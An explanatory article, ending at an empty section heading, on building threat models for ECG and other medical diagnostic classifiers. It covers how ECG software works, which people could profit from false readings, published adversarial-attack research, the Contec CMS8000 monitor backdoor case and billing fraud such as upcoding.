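# Threat models for clinical diagnostic software: who would gain from fooling an ECG or other medical classifier, and what limits them

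## What a threat model is and how software reads an electrocardiogram

An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a recording of the heart's electrical activity from electrodes on the skin. Doctors use it to look for arrhythmias, which are abnormal or irregular heartbeats, and software now does much of the first reading. The core of that software is a classifier, a model that assigns one of several labels to a heartbeat or a stretch of recording. Someone who alters the recording or the classifier may be able to make the report show a healthy heart as ill or an ill heart as healthy. A threat model is a statement of who might attack a system in this way, why, with what access and knowledge, and which attacks the defender intends to withstand.

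A lot can depend on one such reading, as with Zio XT, a chest patch from the company iRhythm. According to NICE, which advises the National Health Service in England on medical technology, the wearer sticks a single-lead sensor (it records the heart from one angle) to the upper left chest, keeps it on for up to 14 days and posts it back to the company. iRhythm's algorithm analyses the recording, overseen by the company's technicians, and the clinician who prescribed the patch receives a report. The patch and the reading together cost £265 per patient before tax.

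That report can settle a diagnosis. *Active Monitoring for AtriaL FIbrillation (AMALFI)* (2025) is the protocol of a screening trial for atrial fibrillation, a disorganised rhythm of the heart's upper chambers that raises the risk of stroke. The trial counted 30 continuous seconds of it on the patch as a diagnosis. iRhythm's technicians reviewed what the algorithm had flagged, the study team in Oxford did not read the traces again, and the protocol required no further test, though a family doctor could order one. A diagnosis often leads to treatment. In the Swedish trial behind *Systematic, randomized atrial fibrillation screening using detailed phenotyping* (2025), 36 people in the invited groups turned out to have atrial fibrillation, 21 of them detected by the patch. Doctors prescribed anticoagulants, drugs that prevent clots but make bleeding more likely, to 31 of the 36.

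Payment can depend on the same line of the report. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) explains that in the United States, what an insurer pays for a patient often depends on the diagnosis codes, and insurers often demand a particular test as proof. A clinic that bills for treating an arrhythmia could then rely on the patch for its evidence.

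### What the recording shows

A normal heartbeat starts with an electrical signal from the sinoatrial node, a cluster of cells high in the right atrium (one of the two upper chambers). As the signal spreads across the atria, it produces a low bump on the trace called the P wave. It then crosses a junction into the ventricles, the lower chambers. Activating them produces the QRS complex, a tall spike that normally lasts 80 to 100 milliseconds in adults. The T wave follows as the ventricles reset. Cardiologists look at the order, shape and spacing of these marks. A spike that comes too early, or a wide one with no P wave before it, suggests that the beat started in the wrong place.

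*A Systematic Review of ECG Arrhythmia Classification* (Silva et al., 2025) separates arrhythmias that are isolated odd beats from those that only appear over a run of beats, and treats the second kind as more urgent to identify. Many arrhythmias are harmless, but ventricular fibrillation is fatal without immediate care, and atrial fibrillation is a slower, chronic danger. Finding arrhythmias by eye is tedious because a monitor worn for two weeks records about 1.4 million beats at 70 beats a minute.

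The usual standard for evaluating beat-reading software comes from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI) and sorts 15 types of beat into five classes. This table gives counts from Silva and colleagues for the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database, a public set of 48 half-hour recordings that Beth Israel Hospital collected between 1975 and 1979.

| Class | Name | What it covers | Beats in MIT-BIH |
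|---|---|---|---|
| N | Normal | Ordinary beats, plus bundle branch block beats (the signal takes a faulty route through the ventricles) and some escape beats (a backup site fires when the normal signal is late) | 90,631 |
| S | Supraventricular ectopic | Premature beats that start above the ventricles | 2,781 |
| V | Ventricular ectopic | Beats that start in the ventricles | 7,236 |
| F | Fusion | A normal and a ventricular beat merging into one | 803 |
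| Q | Unknown | Beats involving a pacemaker, and beats nobody can classify | 8,043 |

N is broader than "healthy" because it includes beats with bundle branch block, which is itself a fault. Q is nearly empty in practice, because researchers following the standard remove the four recordings from patients with pacemakers, which leaves 15 Q beats. *Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks as Lightweight Hardware Classifiers* (2026) therefore drops Q and uses the other four classes. That paper also puts atrial and junctional escape beats in S, while Silva and colleagues put them in N, so the labels vary a little between studies.

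Accuracy figures can be misleading. About 83% of the beats in the database are normal, so a program that labelled every beat N would be right 83% of the time and miss every arrhythmia. Many studies also train and test on beats from the same patients, so the model learns those patients' quirks and scores close to 100%. One design that Silva and colleagues describe reached 98.26% on a random split of the data but 92.07% on patients who were not in its training data. A defender needs the second figure because it shows how often the software errs on new patients when nobody is attacking it.

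Commercial services go beyond the five AAMI classes. For example, iRhythm's algorithm looks for 13 arrhythmias, plus normal rhythm and noise. The AAMI list leaves out atrial fibrillation because it is a property of a rhythm rather than of a single beat, although some newer systems, such as the one in *A Novel end-to-end Digital Health System Using Deep Learning-based ECG Analysis* (2026), also attach that label to individual beats. An attacker needs to alter less than a second of signal to forge a single V beat, but would have to keep up the deception for thirty seconds to forge the AMALFI diagnosis.

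### From signal to report

Most systems go through the same four steps, and each of them gets in an attacker's way to some degree.

The software first filters the signal. *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals* (Ono, Sugawara and colleagues, 2021) lists the common sources of noise: slow drift at around 0.5 Hz (cycles per second) from badly placed electrodes, the patient's movements at 1 to 10 Hz, and mains interference at 50 to 60 Hz. Filters remove frequencies outside a chosen band, including any part of an attacker's added signal that falls outside it.

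Next, the software finds the heartbeats. A common method keeps the frequencies typical of the QRS complex, squares the result so that the spikes stand out, and marks a beat wherever the signal crosses a threshold that adjusts during the recording. A poorly designed added signal can register as an extra heartbeat and disrupt everything after it. Ono and colleagues found that the simplest way for an attacker to avoid this was to keep the added signal weak.

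The classifier then takes a short segment around each spike and estimates how likely each class is. Other classifiers label a longer stretch of recording without splitting it into beats, and some detect atrial fibrillation this way.

The last step is the report, and services differ in how many people review it. iRhythm has technicians check the findings. It claims on its *AVALON* page that physicians agree with 99% of the results, which could mean that the reports are very good or that few physicians overrule them. Other developers want to send the software's findings straight to the physician.

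### The parts of a threat model

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), define a threat model as a formal statement of when a system is meant to be secure. Their example of a good threat model for an image classifier limits how far an attacker may distort the picture and gives the attacker full knowledge of the model. The defender then claims 90% accuracy under those conditions. Others can test such a claim and prove it wrong. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), argue that without a threat model, claims for a defence tend to be either impossible or trivial to refute.

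Carlini and colleagues build theirs from the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For a clinic it helps to split things a little further, into goal, gain, access, knowledge and constraints. Take a person who wears the patch at home and wants to avoid the cost of treatment:

- The goal is the false output this person wants, a report with no arrhythmia in it.
- The gain is what the output brings, in this case money not spent. Security research often leaves it out. Carlini and colleagues concede in a footnote that attacks on self-driving cars, a favourite example in their field, may offer real attackers little financial reward.
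- Access covers what the person can touch or change. The wearer has the sensor for two weeks and never gets near the company's servers.
- Knowledge covers what the person can find out, such as published methods and public heartbeat data.
- Constraints are the limits on the attempt: the filter, the technicians, the cost of equipment, the risk to the wearer's own health.

The standard way to write the constraint on an attacker in this literature is D(*x*, *x′*) ≤ ε, where *x* is a natural input, *x′* is an altered version of it, D measures the distance between them, and ε is a small limit. The difference between *x* and *x′* is called the perturbation. If *x′* meets this constraint and the model mislabels it, it is an adversarial example, an input that someone has changed to make the model give the wrong label. For an ECG, D could be the largest change in voltage at any sampled instant, so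 that ε caps the change at every instant. The constraint is meant to keep the change small enough that the true diagnosis stays the same, so the new label must be wrong.

Carlini and colleagues describe this constraint as highly limited and a poor match for real threats. They defend it as a minimum because a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks. Keeping the perturbation small also matters less in a clinic where nobody looks at the trace, since the attacker then only has to fool the software.

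A team can use a finished threat model to decide which attacks to spend money defending against, which to leave to existing checks such as the technicians, and which to accept. The team can also use it to determine what a test has to show. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, notes that success rates are meaningful only under a defined threat model and that rates from different threat models cannot be compared.

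### Kinds of attack, and how much the attacker knows

NIST (2025), the American standards institute, sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen. In an evasion attack, the model is already trained and the attacker changes only its input. In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the training data, or the model's parameters and updates, during training so that the model learns the wrong thing. The person with the patch could attempt evasion, but poisoning would require a way into the company's training data or its software supply. Finlayson and colleagues stress that evasion requires little access, since anyone who submits data can attempt it without reaching the model or the computers that run it.

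Threat models also classify attackers by how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows its internals, including its design and training data. A black-box attacker sees only its outputs, or nothing at all. NIST calls everything in between gray-box. A black-box attacker can still use a transfer attack, which is built on a substitute model and then used on the real one. Ono and colleagues expect that even patients could carry out a black-box attack, because ECG datasets are public, and that insiders at a healthcare provider might have white-box access.

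A defender has to decide how much knowledge to assume an attacker has. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the access ordinary users have. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner argue that any compelling threat model should at least let the attacker know the model's architecture and training method, and query the model. Carlini and colleagues go further and assume the attacker has complete knowledge of the defence. They follow Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that security should not depend on a secret design.

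How much a threat model should assume the attacker knows depends mostly on its purpose. A defence should be tested against an attacker with full knowledge, because secrets leak and a defence that withstands that attacker will also withstand one who knows less. If the purpose is to judge which attacks are likely, the model should assume what real attackers know, which is usually incomplete. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) criticises the research literature for treating knowledge and capabilities as either present or absent.

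### False alarms and missed illness

A classifier can raise a false alarm, reporting an arrhythmia that is not there, or miss an illness that is, and the rates of these two errors vary separately. *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography* (Johnson, Zadrozniak and colleagues, 2025) compared certified technicians with an AI model called DeepRhythmAI on 14,606 recordings, with panels of cardiologists judging a sample of the events that either had found. The model missed a critical arrhythmia in 3.2 of every 1,000 patients and the technicians in 44.3. The model also raised more false alarms, 12 per 1,000 days of recording compared with 5 for the technicians. One of the affiliations on the paper is Medicalgorithmics, the Warsaw company that makes the model.

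Johnson and colleagues conclude that the model could safely replace the technicians, with a physician confirming only the episodes it picks out. Their results support this for honest errors, but deliberate errors are different because a physician would still review a forged arrhythmia, while nobody would have a reason to open a trace with a forged normal reading.

Ono and colleagues describe a patient who, to avoid paying for procedures or medication, wants the software to miss an arrhythmia, and hospital staff who want it to report a false one so they can charge for unnecessary care. An experiment that counts every wrong label as a success therefore overstates the danger from both, since mislabeling a V beat as S does not help a patient who needs it labeled N. Most people with a motive would need a targeted attack, which aims at one chosen label.

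### Where the idea came from

Finlayson and colleagues popularized the idea with their 2018 preprint. They built classifiers for photographs of the retina, chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions, and fooled all three with white-box and black-box attacks. They also described how payment works in American healthcare, and predicted that insurers would come to require an algorithm to confirm some diagnoses, which would make fooling the algorithm profitable. *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) made the case in *Science*, this time with legal scholars as co-authors. Work on ECGs stayed in simulation until Ono and colleagues fed an artificial signal into a physical sensor. Later work also studied defences, as in *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* (2024).

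To build a threat model for a clinical classifier, a team first maps the path from electrode to decision and notes who can reach each part of it. It then lists the people who would gain from a false result, financially or otherwise, and checks whether the attack each would need works on that kind of system. Even a working attack may be pointless if there is an easier way to get the same result, such as submitting someone else's recording, so the team compares the two. It then ranks the remaining threats by severity and ease before choosing defences.

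## Mapping the path from electrode to decision, and who can reach each part

The map follows the ECG signal from the patient's skin to a decision about treatment or payment. At each point, the team lists what someone could change, who has access and what that person would need to know.

Published maps of this path tend to be short. Ono and colleagues' map has three parts: a wearable sensor, a central classifier and the healthcare provider who acts on the result. They found no standard system to copy, so they sketched what they expected future services to look like. *Adversarial Attacks to Machine Learning-Based Smart Healthcare Systems* (Newaz, Haque and colleagues, 2020) describes a longer chain for patients who wear several sensors. Each device turns the body's signal into digital data and sends it over Bluetooth or a similar link to a phone, laptop or watch. The data then goes to a database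 and on to a central computer, which runs the classifier. The computer can act on its own, for example by giving a new dose of medicine, and it sends its analysis to the hospital or doctor.

Neither map continues to the medical record or the bill. The table below does.

| Point on the path | What someone could change | Who can touch it | What they would need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrode | Who wears it, where it sits, or the signal it picks up | The wearer, anyone at home, the staff who fit it | Nothing technical to put it on another person; the filters and the timing of the heartbeat to add a signal that fools the classifier |
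| Device | The stored recording, the patient's name on it, or the device's own software | The wearer, clinic staff, the manufacturer, resellers | How the device stores data and accepts updates |
| Phone or gateway | The data it passes on, or the account it belongs to | The wearer, or someone who has broken into the phone | The app's login and data format |
| Network | Data on its way, or where the data goes | Hospital IT staff, the network's operator, an intruder | The addresses and protocol, and whether the link has encryption |
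| Server | Stored recordings and the names on them | The service's staff, its cloud host, an intruder | A working login and how the service files its recordings |
| Classifier | Its parameters, its alarm thresholds or its training data | Developers, data suppliers, the cloud host | How the developers train and test the model |
| Human reader | The finding, by confirming or overruling it | Technicians and physicians | Which findings a colleague will recheck |
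| Medical record | The report or the diagnosis code | Clinicians, billing staff, administrators, an intruder | The record system and the codes |
| Treatment or payment | The prescription or the claim | The prescriber, the billing office, the insurer | What evidence the payer asks for |

Fooling the classifier with an added signal takes more knowledge than almost anything else in the table. The attacker has to understand filters, beat detection and how such models fail, while a billing clerk who wants a different diagnosis on the claim only has to choose another code.

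Newaz and colleagues split what an attacker might know about the software into four parts: the range of values each device produces, which devices the system has and how it relates their readings, the list of possible labels, and the type of model. An attacker can know any of these without the others. The labels are probably the easiest to find, because they appear in the reports.

They also asked how few devices an attacker would have to alter. In their example, altering only the oxygen sensor might be enough to make a stressed patient look like one having a heart attack. A map for a hospital ward should therefore include every sensor that feeds the classifier, even when the diagnosis concerns the heart.

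### Where a person checks the reading

Real services differ in where the classifier runs and in who looks at its output before anyone acts.

The wearer of a Zio XT patch posts the whole device back to iRhythm, so the recording doesn't pass through a phone or a network on the way. Someone who wanted to alter it in transit would have to intercept a parcel. After the algorithm has analysed a recording, people look only at what it flagged. In the AMALFI trial these people are technicians, and in the service that Johnson and colleagues propose they are physicians. A map of either service needs one branch for recordings in which the algorithm flags something, which leads to a person who looks at the trace, and another for recordings in which it finds nothing, which may lead to a person who only reads a summary.

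A standard hospital ECG lasts ten seconds and uses ten electrodes to record twelve views of the heart, called leads. The machine usually prints its own interpretation on the page. In that case the classifier runs inside the device, so someone who can change the machine's software can also change the reading. Hospitals normally treat the printed interpretation as provisional until a physician confirms it. The physician sees the whole trace on one page, so a false "normal" gets the same review as a false alarm. But a doctor in an emergency department may act on the printout well before a cardiologist confirms it, and some ambulance services have let the machine's detection of a heart attack alert the hospital.

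A smartwatch wearer is the first person to act on a result, before anyone has checked it. An Apple Watch shows the result of a 30-second ECG immediately, and the wearer decides whether to send the trace to a doctor. Irregular-pulse alerts usually come from a light sensor on the back of the watch, so a map that starts at the electrode would miss them. A doctor should still look at an ECG trace before diagnosing atrial fibrillation, so the alert alone should not lead to treatment.

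Bedside monitors have to react in seconds, so the alarm sounds before a nurse checks the patient. Some hospitals also have staff who watch many patients' traces from a central station. A forged alarm sends the nurse on an unnecessary visit and makes them trust the monitor a little less. If a forged normal signal hides a real emergency, no alarm sounds and the patient may go unchecked until the next routine visit.

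Ono and colleagues concede that their reference model disregards human operators. Their attack adds noticeable noise to the trace, and they expect that a specialist who looked at it would become suspicious. They point out that this observer would be hospital staff, which makes staff more likely attackers, since the person who should raise the alarm could be the one who tampered with the sensor. Whether this works depends on the service. On a ward, the same nurse may fit the electrodes and watch the screen. With the patch, clinic staff can fit the sensor, but iRhythm's technicians read the recording, so a dishonest clinic would have to get a forged trace past them.

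### Who the attackers could be

Ono and colleagues name four possible attackers. Chang, Liu and colleagues (2024) name five in *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), a survey for which they collected 101 papers on the security and privacy of healthcare AI.

| Attacker | Access and knowledge according to Ono and colleagues | Access and knowledge according to Chang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Holds the device while wearing it; black-box, with public ECG data to practise on | Usually no access to the hospital's system, but can alter data that patients supply themselves; black-box or gray-box |
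| Hospital staff | At least as much access to the device as the patient; possibly white-box, through inside information | Can choose the model's input and query it for results; usually black-box |
| Device manufacturer | The most extensive access to the device, including during production; at least black-box | Not on the list |
| Model service provider | Not on the list | Access ranges from the training data to the model itself; white-box |
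| Third-party organisation, such as an insurer or pharmacy | Very limited access to the device, so needs a partner | Limited access and knowledge, so likely to work with others |
| Cybercriminal | Not on the list | Usually no direct control of the model or training data, but can break in through known weaknesses or by deceiving staff; gray-box or black-box |

The two lists disagree most about hospital staff. Ono and colleagues built their attack with full knowledge of the classifier, and it still changed only a few beats in each trial. They concluded that a black-box version would have little chance of working, and that hospital staff were the best candidates to carry out an attack because only staff might know how the model works. Chang and colleagues assume that staff usually have only black-box access. If so, staff lack the knowledge that made the attack possible.

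Chang and colleagues' assumption fits a patch service better, because the clinic receives only a report. A hospital that trains its own classifier is closer to the setting Ono and colleagues assume, although even there the nurse who fits the electrodes is unlikely to have the model's parameters.

How easily someone can query the software also varies between services. A clinic testing how iRhythm's software reacts to altered signals would have to pay £265 for each patch and then wait for the report. Someone with a 12-lead machine can take as many recordings as they like and read the machine's interpretation within seconds. A watch owner can do the same at home, and so has more opportunity to experiment than many clinics. Chang and colleagues count seeing the model's explanations as a separate kind of access. An ECG report that prints the stretch of trace behind each finding gives an attacker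 some of this access.

The lists treat patients differently partly because they describe different systems. Chang and colleagues assume a hospital that takes its own measurements, and treat data from patients as an exception that telemedicine is making more common. In Ono and colleagues' model, the patient wears the sensor at home, so all the data comes through the patient.

Chang and colleagues are not quite consistent about the company that runs the model. They report that researchers usually consider it "honest-but-curious", meaning that it runs the model correctly but may pry into the data. They also test an attack in which a malicious provider helps healthcare practitioners file false insurance claims. A team should decide which assumption to make about its own supplier and write it down, because according to the table of access, such a supplier can reach nearly everything.

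Neither list names the technicians who review recordings, though a technician can change a finding without knowing anything about the model. The lists also separate companies that may be a single company. iRhythm, for example, supplies the patch, the algorithm and the reviewers. Both papers add that attackers can work together. An insurer or pharmacy with money at stake can't reach the sensor, but it could pay someone who can.

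### The Contec CMS8000 monitor

The CMS8000, made by the Chinese company Contec, is a bedside monitor that tracks a patient's ECG, heart rate, blood oxygen, blood pressure, temperature and breathing. On 30 January 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, issued warnings about it.

After an outside researcher reported a flaw in Contec's CMS8000 monitor to CISA, Contec sent the agency two new versions of the software as a fix. CISA found the same hidden function in both of them and in an older version, according to its report *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* (2025). When the function runs, the monitor switches on its own network port, even if the software has left the port off, and looks for files at a fixed internet address. If it finds them, it copies them over its own programs without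 checking where they came from or recording what it replaced. Whoever controls the address could take full control of the monitor.

The monitor also sent patient data to the same address. CISA's team found this on a simulated network, using an invented patient and a connected blood pressure cuff, oxygen sensor and ECG. The monitor began streaming the patient's data as soon as it started up, through a port that computers normally use for printing. Public records list the address as belonging to a university. The team saw the monitor try to reach the university but did not observe any actual communication with it.

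CISA's later advisory, *Contec Health CMS8000 Patient Monitor (Update A)*, lists four vulnerabilities. The most severe scores 9.8 out of 10. An attacker could exploit it by sending the monitor specially formed network messages, with no login and no help from anyone at the bedside, and could attack every vulnerable monitor on a shared network at once. The hidden update function scores lower, at 7.5, partly because someone has to start an update from the menu or press a button while the monitor is starting up.

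Whether Contec planted the function on purpose is in dispute. Researchers at the security company Claroty bought a monitor, read the software off its memory chip, and concluded in *Do the CONTEC CMS8000 Patient Monitors Contain a Chinese Backdoor?* that the cause was most likely insecure design. Contec's manuals print the address and tell hospitals to assign it to their own central monitoring server, so a monitor on a network set up that way would contact a computer inside the hospital. On this account, Contec's error was to pick an address on the public internet, so monitors on any other network try to send their data outside.

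CISA had argued that a genuine update system would check its files and track versions, and that a bare IP address makes a link easier to deny than a registered domain name. Claroty explains the address better, since a company hiding a backdoor would be unlikely to print its destination in the manual, but the missing checks are equally dangerous whichever explanation is right.

If Contec acted deliberately, the attacker is the manufacturer, as in Ono and colleagues' list. If it was careless, the attacker could be anyone who controls the address or can impersonate it on the hospital's network. Researchers at Claroty had already demonstrated the impersonation at Claroty's 2022 conference, where they took over a monitor. Their attack scenarios included faking a patient's vital signs. They did not need to know anything about a classifier, and even a perfect one would not have helped, because its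 input would have been false.

The agencies advised taking the monitors off the network and no longer using any that depended on remote viewing. FDA's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025) also advises staff to compare the vital signs on the screen with the patient's actual condition. That is a good check against forged data, but only someone in the room can do it. The FDA knew of no incidents, injuries or deaths, and CISA had received no reports of exploitation. This is somewhat reassuring, but a hospital would find little evidence of an attack through a function that keeps no log of what it overwrites.

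On 2 July 2025 the FDA announced a patch from Contec that removes the monitor's networking, so staff can use it only at the bedside. Hospitals have to request the patch from Contec, and the FDA advised patients and caregivers not to install it themselves.

According to the FDA's notice, Epsimed sold Contec's monitor as the MN-120, so a hospital that searched its inventory for "Contec" would have missed it. The FDA had authorised only wired versions but knew of some with Wi-Fi or cellular connections, so a map based on the authorised specification could omit a wireless link.

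Politicians have treated the case mainly as a problem with Chinese equipment. The Florida Attorney General's Office accuses Contec of concealing serious security problems and of claiming FDA approval that the monitors did not have (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Issues Subpoenas to Companies Selling Medical Devices*, 2025). In March 2026 the governor of Texas told state health agencies and public universities to review their security and purchasing policies (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs State Health Agencies to Address Potential CCP-Connected Cybersecurity Risks*, 2026). Phil Englert of Health-ISAC, through which healthcare bodies share information about threats, responded that the organisation had seen no evidence of a rising foreign threat to medical devices (Health-ISAC, *Texas Gov. Orders State Review of Chinese-Made Medtech*, 2026). Sorting equipment by country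 would have caught this monitor but would miss the same mistakes in one made elsewhere, and the flaw with the highest score was an ordinary programming error.

### Leaving out the people and the payment rule

The usual mistake in mapping this path is to draw the model in detail and stop at its output. Chang and colleagues found that 43.8% of the studies they surveyed concerned evasion with adversarial examples, so a team that builds its map from those studies will tend to put the model at the centre.

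One sign of the mistake is that nobody on the team can say what happens after the classifier gives a wrong label. Ono and colleagues' injected signal produced a few extra premature beats. Many healthy people have some of those, so a physician might do nothing about them, and an insurer might refuse to pay for treating them. Forging the sustained rhythm that AMALFI required is a different task. A team can't tell which forgery to worry about until it knows what the person reading the ECG looks for and what the payer accepts.

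The payment rule can also decide whether anyone has a reason to fool the classifier. Suppose two clinics use identical software. One clinic's insurer pays on the diagnosis code and never asks for a recording, so a dishonest employee would change the code and leave the ECG alone. The other's insurer requires the automated report with every claim, which gives the employee a reason to tamper with the ECG. The clinics need different threat models, even though a diagram of their software would be the same.

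Another sign is a list of defences that only change the model, such as retraining it on altered heartbeats. A team can check for this by assuming its classifier never makes a mistake and asking which attacks would still work. Someone could still put the patch on a relative, take over a bedside monitor, overrule a finding or edit the record. If the team's map has no place for these attacks, the team needs to talk to the people who fit the sensors, review the traces and submit the claims.

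## Listing who would gain money from a false result

After drawing the map, the team identifies the people on it whose income depends on the diagnosis. For each person, it records which wrong result would earn them money, how they would receive it and who would be harmed. In billing, the provider delivers care and charges for it, and the payer is the insurer or public scheme that covers the charge.

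| Who gains | The result they want | How the money arrives | Who is hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic that earns a fee per procedure | A false alarm that justifies a procedure | The payer settles a claim for each procedure | Patients who have needless treatment; the payer |
| Insurer that receives more for sicker members, and the firms that find diagnoses for it | A long-term illness on the record of someone who doesn't have it | The government raises its monthly payment for that member | Taxpayers; patients with a false illness on file |
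| Insurer that covers the cost of care | A missed illness, or one that looks too mild to treat | The insurer pays for fewer procedures | Patients who go untreated |
| Heart-monitoring company | Often no false reading at all, only an order for a dearer service | The payer pays more for the monitoring | The payer |
| Sponsor of a drug trial | Scans or traces that make the drug look effective | The regulator approves the drug and sales follow | Patients who take a drug that doesn't work |
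| Company that sells a treatment | A diagnosis or alert that prompts a prescription | Sales | Patients who take a drug they don't need |

Insurers appear twice because they can want opposite errors. Which one they want depends on how they earn their money.

### Payment per procedure and payment per patient

Under fee-for-service payment, a practice earns money for each procedure it performs. Finlayson and colleagues use American dermatology as their example, citing a Florida dermatologist who was sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. A heart clinic could use a false arrhythmia finding to bill for more monitoring or an ablation, exposing the patient to unnecessary risk. In an ablation, a doctor destroys the small area of heart tissue that sets off the abnormal rhythm.

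In Medicare Advantage, by contrast, private insurers cover people enrolled in Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people, and the government pays the insurers a monthly sum for each member. According to the Department of Justice's *United States Announces $36.5 Million Settlement Of Medicare Fraud Lawsuit*, the agency that runs Medicare combines each member's diagnoses and demographic facts into a risk score, and pays more for members with higher scores. This gives insurers a reason to cover sick people, but it also rewards them for every extra diagnosis that counts towards the score.

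The Wall Street Journal reported that a visiting nurse diagnosed a retired accountant, surnamed Lee, with diabetic cataracts. The diagnosis was worth up to about $2,700 a year to her insurer, a unit of UnitedHealth Group. Her own doctor later said that she had neither diabetes nor the clouded vision it sometimes causes. UnitedHealth Group (2024) replied that, under Medicare's guidelines, clinicians should record diabetic cataracts in any patient with confirmed diabetes and cataracts. That guidance could explain a doubtful link between two real conditions, but not a diagnosis in someone who had neither.

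Matrix Medical Network, which carried out home visits for more than 30 insurers, generally charged $350 to $450 per visit. A single diagnosis worth $2,700 would cover that fee at least six times over in the first year.

The monthly payment doesn't depend on what the insurer spends on the illness, so the most profitable member has a serious diagnosis on file and needs little care. The Lown Institute's *How one Medicare Advantage insurer made billions from overdiagnosis* notes that insurers generally want to reduce overdiagnosis and overtreatment to save money. Under Medicare Advantage, insurers gain from extra diagnoses but still save money by limiting treatment. An insurer might therefore welcome a patch report showing atrial fibrillation but not want the patient to have an ablation.

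### Four imagined frauds

Finlayson and colleagues described how four people might profit from fooling a medical image classifier. Their attacks on such classifiers succeeded in the laboratory, but the payment arrangements in these scenarios are hypothetical.

An insurer that wants to stop needless surgery might require a classifier to confirm from a photograph that each skin lesion needs removing. A dermatologist could then get an operation approved by adding noise to the photograph that is too faint to see. If the dermatologist chooses borderline lesions, on which specialists disagree, a human reviewer would find it very hard to prove that anything is wrong.

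Finlayson and colleagues suppose that the FDA comes to require software to measure tumours on chest scans in cancer trials. A drug company whose trial depends on those measurements could alter the scans before the software measures them, and could even publish the altered scans without anyone noticing. The company would stand to gain far more than a surgeon's fee, since one study that Finlayson and colleagues cite put the median revenue from a cancer drug at $1.67 billion four years after approval. They don't discuss one obstacle, which is that many trials compare two groups of patients and hide who received the drug. Shrinking every tumour on every scan would help both groups equally, so the company would first have to break that secrecy to learn which scans to alter. A trial with no comparison group would lack this protection.

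In the insurer's case, the government requires it to cover eye surgery for any patient whom a classifier confirms as having diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. The insurer can't change the rule, so it adds noise to photographs of mild cases to make the classifier label them healthy. This saves the insurer the cost of the operations, but some patients may lose sight that surgery could have preserved. The insurer would need access to the photographs before they reached the classifier. It could get that access if it ran the classifier itself, but then it could also just raise the threshold for a positive result.

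An ophthalmologist who earns money from treating retinopathy could stick onto the clinic's camera lens a small patch whose pattern makes an outside company's classifier read every photograph as diseased. A check for edited image files would find nothing, because nobody has to edit one. But a clinic where every patient is ill would stand out in the insurer's data, so the doctor would probably have to take the patch off for most patients.

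### How far payers rely on algorithms

All four frauds need a payer or regulator that acts on the classifier's reading, as Finlayson and colleagues predicted in 2018 that insurers would.

Finlayson's *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019), written to accompany the article in *Science*, was more cautious. He could find no insurer or regulator that used image-reading software to approve anything, and he called the imaging attacks hypothetical. Insurers mostly used machine learning to make a first decision on whether to pay claims, and many had begun to use software to analyze doctors' notes.

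By 2026 the US government was also relying heavily on software to look for fraud in claims. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *National Health Care Fraud Takedown Results in 455 Defendants Charged* (2026) describes how a Justice Department analytics team noticed a spike in payments for amniotic-tissue wound coverings, which led to prosecutions. Other analysts found that a company had billed Illinois for counselling patients on days when the patients were in hospital elsewhere. The Justice Department's fraud division has agreed with the Medicare agency to run its own AI tools alongside Medicare's data.

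These tools check codes, dates and amounts. None of the fraud cases described below depended on a payer's own classifier reading a scan or an ECG. A private insurer could still require one, so a team should ask the payers it deals with. Trials have come a little closer to the imagined arrangement. In AMALFI, the screening trial described earlier, the patch report alone could be enough to establish a diagnosis.

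A payer can also depend on a classifier it doesn't run. Medicare requires the medical record to support each diagnosis code, and an automated ECG report is part of that record. An auditor who accepts the report as proof relies on the software that generated it.

### Upcoding and claims craftsmanship

Upcoding means billing under a diagnosis or procedure code that pays more than the facts support. Claims craftsmanship is a milder practice in which several codes may fit the same visit, and the provider chooses the combination that pays best or is least likely to be refused. Clinicians told Finlayson that they got no formal feedback on why insurers refused their claims, so billing staff learned by trial and error. Hospitals spend up to $99,000 per physician per year on billing, by the figure he cites, and some providers were already buying software to optimise their claims.

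Finlayson argues that when a clinic tries different code combinations until the insurer's software approves one, it is already carrying out an adversarial attack, or at least the beginning of one. For a few years researchers had concentrated on changes to images too small for people to see. Finlayson prefers a broader definition, taken from Gilmer and colleagues, under which any input counts if an adversary supplied it to influence the model, even an unaltered one found by guessing and checking. By this definition the clinic's attempts are a black-box attack, with each claim serving as a query. He also points out that a 2004 paper, *Adversarial Classification*, treated fraud detection as one of the field's problems, together with spam.

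Finlayson concedes that the attack is technically fairly boring, and says the examples were mainly meant to show that people in healthcare already have motives to shape their data.

His argument is convincing for claims craftsmanship, where the provider is probing a model's decisions, but weaker for plain upcoding. If a clinic submits a false code and the payer's computer pays the matching amount, the computer has processed the code correctly and no model has misjudged anything. Upcoding is therefore good evidence that people will falsify a diagnosis for money, but it is little help in judging whether they would do so by fooling a classifier.

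The broader definition also covers choosing among genuine images or recordings. Clinics often take several images of the same patient, and Finlayson thought many doctors who would never submit a stranger's scan might be comfortable choosing the image most likely to win approval. With an ECG machine that prints its own interpretation, a clinic could take several ten-second recordings and file the one the software labeled abnormal.

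### Diagnoses that the tests did not support

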